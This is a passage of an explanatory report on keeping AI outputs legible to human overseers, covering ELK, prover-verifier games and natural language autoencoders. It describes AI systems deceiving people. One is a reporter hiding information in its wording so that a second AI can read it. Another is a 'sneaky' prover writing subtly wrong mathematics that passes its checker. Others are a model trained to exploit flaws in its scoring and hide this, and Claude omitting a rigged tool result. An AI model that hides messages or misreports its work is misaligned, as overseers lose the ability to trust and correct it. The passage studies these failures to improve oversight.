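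The organisation's counterexample is steganography, hiding one message inside another. The reporter can give the answers people expect and convey the rest of its information through its choice of words. If every answer has two equally natural wordings, 20 answers can carry 20 hidden bits, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. For questions that people can't answer, the reporter can also reply "yes" or "no" according to a code. The second AI learns the code, so the reporter earns its reward even though people see ordinary sentences that may be false. The contest's rules, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, had warned entrants to expect counterexamples in which "you get what you train for".

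Entrants suggested several fixes. Developers could remove variations in wording or allow only a small set of answers. They could also require the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately, or limit the second AI's computing power, which would make complicated codes harder for it to read.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter might still hide information in details that nothing else determines, such as, in an extreme case, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could refuse to ask about that, but a possible burglary leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The organisation acknowledged that encoding information this way might be too hard to compute. It treated the claim that a reporter could do so as an extra pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes to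 proposals that only this objection could defeat.

Replacing the second AI with a person would remove codes that people can't read, but it wouldn't make the reporter honest. The organisation argues that a human simulator could be even more useful to a person, because it answers as if the world works the way the person expects. Training several reporters and requiring them to agree has a similar weakness, since it helps only if some of them are already honest. These worst-case arguments aren't backed by experiments, but they show why a training signal needs targets whose true values the developer knows independently, and why a correct answer from an AI reader isn't enough.

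### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They then tested whether people could check the solutions too. The verifier serves as a proxy reader and is trained to predict whether a solution is correct.

A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role, it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts, to expose the verifier's mistakes. Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution (completeness) and reject every incorrect one that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness).

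All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. The problems were school mathematics with known answers, including 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated, and the prover and verifier trained on separate halves. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples came from the starting model and, after the first round, from earlier provers as well.
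2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning against that verifier, with both roles equally likely.

Both models then went back to their starting parameters. Only the verifier's collection of examples carried over, and it now included the latest tricks.

The prover's reward depended on how far a solution's score was above the average for the same problem and role. In the helpful role, a solution 1.5 above average earned 1.5 if it was correct and −1.5 if it was not. The sneaky role reversed these signs. In either role, a solution below average got −1, so correctness affected the reward only when a solution was more convincing than average.

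Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. The verifier did not become steadily harder to fool, and the two roles kept easily recognisable styles, which the researchers suspect the verifier could learn to recognise instead of checking the mathematics. With the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

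The sneaky solutions became subtler. In an early solution to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, the prover speculated about the seller's motives and the meaning of "lemonade". In a later problem, two flatmates had to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covered 400 square feet per gallon. The solution was orderly and sensible, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75.

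The size of the verifier made a large difference. The sizes below compare the computing power used in the models' initial training.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Largely similar training, with helpful provers that became more accurate |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

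When trained with the smallest verifier, the prover wrote one solution that repeatedly stated a plan to "define some useful concepts" and then turned a question about ages into one about dollars. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as an explanation for the results with the smallest and largest verifiers. They also suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

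### The timed test with people

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover after successive rounds with a verifier 1/1,000 of its size, and from a comparison model trained only to get the right answer. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions, and excluded problems that a model always got right or always got wrong, as well as four contractors who did no better than chance. No contractor worked for more than four hours or learned whether their judgements were right.

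The comparison model was the most accurate at mathematics, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. They later became largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately each round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct.

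Kirchner and colleagues give the contractors' accuracy only in charts. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other to produce clearer more verifiable text* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the comparison model's solutions as on those from the new method. The study does not compare the verifier's accuracy with the contractors' on the same solutions, so it does not measure inflation. It does show that training against this proxy improved human performance, which a rise in the proxy's own score could not show.

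The result comes from a narrow case. The contractors judged ordinary school mathematics, and the prover started from a model that had learned from human-written solutions, so it had little reason to invent a notation like BabelTele. The main test also left out the sneaky solutions. An earlier pilot included them, and people became worse at spotting the errors in later rounds. But that pilot had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

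Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The prover eventually learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Adding those solutions to the verifier's training generally made it harder to fool. However, the pilot found no significant improvement in people's judgements, so a more robust verifier didn't clearly lead to more readable solutions.

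### Is a weaker reader a safer target?

In principle, the best proxy for training can do nothing that people can't. If the proxy and people would guess equally well without the message, people could get at least as much usable information from the message as the proxy does, so training that raises the proxy's usable information also raises this minimum. Actual people may still get less than the minimum.

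A low score doesn't show that a proxy meets this condition. In another invented example, the developer repeats the best-of-eight selection with two weaker readers:

| Reader that chooses the drafts | Its score with A | Its score with B | People's score on the chosen drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strong proxy | 90% | 95% | 43% |
| Weak reader that can't read the code | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Weak reader that knows the code | 60% | 65% | 43% |

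Training a sender to satisfy the weak reader that knows the code does as much harm as training it to satisfy the strong one, because both readers rank the formats in the same order. Small language models may be like this weak reader when the text is dense and multilingual, since even the smallest model in the BabelTele study could answer most questions about such text. The small verifier worked for school mathematics, but it may not work for messages that are difficult because of their notation.

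A weak reader also makes the sender spell out steps that people don't need and avoid good solutions that the reader can't follow. This can reduce accuracy, and the loss is known as the legibility tax. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility* reports that training with a prover-verifier game kept half of the improvement from training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original study's final accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% without it.

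Kim and Lee reran the game on a smaller scale, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier. They also tested a change that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested, in which one model, the solver, trains only to get the right answer and a separate translator rewrites its solution for the verifier. To earn its reward, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

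| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Original kind of prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The rerun reproduced the legibility tax, and the translator removed almost all of it. Kim and Lee caution that their version of the original game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. They did not test people, so their experiment doesn't confirm the finding that people benefit. The translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

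A translator is suitable for helping people check a solver's answers, but less suitable for monitoring how the solver reached them, because the readable version is a new text that may leave out what the solver did. However, Kirchner and colleagues point out that training the original reasoning to look legible could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### Other safeguards during training

Developers can also penalise departures from ordinary language, use several different readers, or test people at intervals. A small penalty may not be enough. Every run by Kirchner and colleagues included a small KL penalty, but the model trained only for correctness still became largely unintelligible. In the best-of-eight example, a penalty of more than 5 points on format B would reverse the choice, but only if the developer could detect the format. Using different readers helps if they make different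 mistakes, but it would do little against BabelTele, which models from six companies could all read. Regular human tests address the problem most directly. The contractors' results at 3,000 and 7,000 training steps show that such tests can detect a decline, but Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled rule for when to stop training. A developer would need about 50 independent human readings before training and another 50 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented fall from 71% to 43%.

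## Training sender and decoder together: natural language autoencoders

In a natural language autoencoder, the sender and reader train at the same time and are never reset, whereas the two models in the prover-verifier games took turns to train and started afresh each round. The autoencoder's reader can therefore learn a code that the sender has only just begun to use. Even a proxy reader that starts with no special abilities could end up reading messages that people can't. This risk is in addition to the ways that training against a fixed proxy can fail.

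Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the system at Anthropic in May 2026. They wanted readable descriptions of activations without having to know beforehand what the activations contained.

### From activation to text and back

Suppose a language model, the target model, is reading an article about Korean history that breaks off in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos". Researchers record the activation at this point in one of the model's middle or later layers and scale it to a length of 1. They then use two adapted copies of the target model:

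1. The verbalizer gets a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The activation itself takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent one word of the prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets of text.
2. The reconstructor gets only this text. It is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that produced the activation, with a learned formula at the end that turns its output into a guess at the original numbers.
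3. The distance between the guess and the original activation is the error that trains both models.

If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its parameters so that the guess moves closer to h. This doesn't work for the verbalizer because its output consists of words, which can't be shifted by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the basic reward. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

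The decodability score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. For example, if always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

The loss does not require readable text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that training favours a description when the reconstructor can use it to reduce the error. An English sentence and a string of nonsense have the same loss if they lead the reconstructor to the same guess.

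### Garbled text with a rising score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first started with plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. In some of these early runs, the text became garbled even though FVE rose. The reconstructor got more information from the text, while people would have got little or nothing from it.

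The researchers therefore added a warm start, a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would need to predict what came next. For the Korean article, one feature was that "Jos" had to be completed as "Joseon Dynasty". They then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the lists. This stage alone typically brought FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

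They also added a KL penalty for drifting from this starting point, like the one in the example with formats A and B. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty discourages descriptions that the reconstructor could use but people couldn't understand. It doesn't check whether a description is true.

During reinforcement learning, FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps added a similar amount. The final systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, training raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

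The descriptions stayed in recognisable English, but their writing quality declined steadily. The researchers had been applying a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. In informal experiments, removing this step produced much better writing at the same FVE, although training was slower. Descriptions with the same decodability score can therefore differ considerably in how well they read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimisation the system would probably develop a private code, but they had not seen this in any run with a warm start.

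### Looking for a private code

If the verbalizer's word choice or the order of its points carried hidden information, rewriting the descriptions should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French, or reordered them before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the loss didn't grow as training went on. FVE fell much more when they shortened the descriptions to a few sentences or deleted contradictory claims, but those changes also remove information that people could have read.

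Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released system for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. When a model from outside the pair reworded the descriptions, the reconstructed activation typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would have moved if the description had been of a different activation. This was evidence against the private dialect Denamganaï had expected to find. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction 15.2% as far, so the reconstructor relied more on word order than on the exact words. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it more than a quarter of the way, and nothing in their wording showed which ones would.

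Another check is to give the descriptions to a reader that didn't train with the sender. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that a reconstructor built for one model could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. The switch made reconstruction worse by about 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement therefore depends on the particular pair, but the part that does need not all be a code the pair shares, since different models may also store the same information differently.

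These tests would miss a code in the content of the descriptions. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev presents a very similar, independently developed system that described a story about Alice giving apples to Bob as one about Sarah giving away marbles. The reconstructor could learn that this description stands for any story in which a girl gives away a number of objects. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention Sarah and the marbles, so the reconstructor would still do well, and a person would still get the wrong story.

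In an experiment that Denamganaï reviews, researchers trained two systems for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in whether their warm starts used ordinary summaries or deliberately implausible ones. A language model then judged which claims in the systems' descriptions were plausible.

| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
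| Implausible summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The second system's descriptions would mislead people almost every time, yet its decodability score was nearly as high. Nobody compared the judge's assessments with people's, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a tenfold difference in plausible claims is hard to attribute to the judge alone.

### True and false claims

The larger systems for Claude models also make many false claims, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about the input text and check them. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention. Descriptions didn't become more accurate as reconstruction improved. In the larger systems, the rate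 of false claims stayed roughly flat through training while FVE rose. In the small system with the ordinary warm start, claims became less plausible.

To test whether the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The results were noisy for individual texts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

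Šekrst and Geld offer a different interpretation, that a claim may help only because its words are close to the subject of the text. This would explain why related false claims matter more than unrelated ones, and true claims would matter most because they tend to be closest. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the second part could be false without lowering the score, although an investigator would care about it most. The deletion test can't settle this, because it covered only claims about the input text and none about what the model was doing with it.

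### Why one wrong word hardly matters

In October 2026, Denamganaï used activations from 40 conversations to test how well the reconstructor could choose between competing descriptions of the same activation. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and its choice was the description whose activation was closer to the original.

The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent versions with one, two or four altered claims, where chance is 50%. With one altered claim, it won 60% (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%). There may still be a weak preference for the truth, because swapping a single word without deliberately changing a claim gave results between 48% and 51%.

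In one conversation, the original description mentioned trademark compliance, and the altered version changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". Most of the text is the same, so the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation from both. On average, changing one word rotated the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the change was almost at right angles to that error.

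This is like standing 22 metres from a wall socket and taking a step of 1.6 metres to the side. The new distance is

√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06

so the step adds only 6 centimetres. Denamganaï measured an increase of the same size in the angle for descriptions with one false claim:

| Change to the description | Increase in the angle to the true activation |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
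| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Replaced by the description of another activation | 23.86° |

A true description in different words therefore scores worse than a false one in nearly the same words. During training, the verbalizer's alternative descriptions usually differ in many words at once, so larger differences easily obscure the tiny penalty for one false claim. Training also never requires the reconstructor to choose between a true and a false description of the same activation. Denamganaï suggests adding this task to the objective.

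The test covers only one small system and assumes that the original descriptions are true, although they often contain false claims. Denamganaï treats the result as an upper limit on what the descriptions can offer a human monitor, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the test compares the reconstructor's guess with the true activation, which people never see. But a person who could read the conversation would know at once whether it was about trademarks or copyright. The result is stronger evidence about what the training rewards than about how well people would do.

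Success at matching descriptions to activations is also weak evidence that the descriptions are informative. Chalnev's system picked the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* says this mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". When GPT-5 used the descriptions to answer yes/no questions about whether the original texts were positive or negative, it got 72.5% right, while a probe trained on the activations got 88.5%. The descriptions were even worse for arithmetic. When the answer had two digits, the first digit appeared in 52% of the descriptions, although a probe could read it from the activation every time.

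### What the descriptions have helped people find

Despite these problems, the descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found them. People formed this hypothesis by reading the descriptions and confirmed it without relying on FVE.

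Other methods supported the descriptions in two more cases. In one, the researchers rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate technique for tracing influences inside the model supported the same explanation. In the other case, the descriptions suggested that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in Claude's activations. This redirected the rhyme about half the time.

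The same researchers tested the descriptions in an audit of a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with the descriptions could do this without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen agents do so with earlier tools. The descriptions also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but did not help agents that could search only the part containing the explanation. Those agents often found it almost immediately without the descriptions. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

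Šekrst and Geld accept that outside checks can confirm a hypothesis, but point out that they are hardest to find where investigators need them most. The descriptions often indicate that Claude suspects it is being tested, and do so less often when researchers make the test more realistic. This is consistent with a real suspicion, but also with an activation that only registers how artificial the prompt looks.

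### Improvements in November 2026

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made several changes to a system for the small model Qwen3-8B. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a weighted summary of activations from earlier in the text. In the last 50 training steps, they also had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This substantially improved the accuracy of the claims, and results clearly worsened on only one of the other evaluations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

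Even the unmodified system could reveal information missing from the target model's answers to direct questions. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. With nearly every prompt wording, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The advantage may disappear with stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

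The study also shows that a rising FVE is a poor guide to when to stop training. All the evaluations improved sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for showing which method the model was using on a mathematics problem, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction may displace details that help an auditor. Other abilities, such as revealing a secret word that the target model had learned to conceal, kept improving for most of the training, so stopping early would forgo some of those gains.

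### The missing test with human readers

None of these studies tested how much people could recover from the descriptions. The auditing agents were language models, as were the readers in most of the other evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to a human test when two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This shows that people and the grader mostly agree on what a description says, but not that people can use it to recover what is in the activation.

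Inflation can't be calculated for FVE itself, because nobody can read a paragraph and write down the 3,584 numbers of a Qwen2.5-7B activation. Researchers would need tasks that both people and a model can do. They could give each reader a description and several texts, and ask which text the description came from. They could also ask questions with known answers about details of the text, such as whether the user wanted advice on trademarks or copyright. People might do well on the first task, since the themes in the descriptions are often right, and badly on the second. Researchers would have to repeat the tests at several points in training, because the descriptions can become less useful while FVE is still rising.
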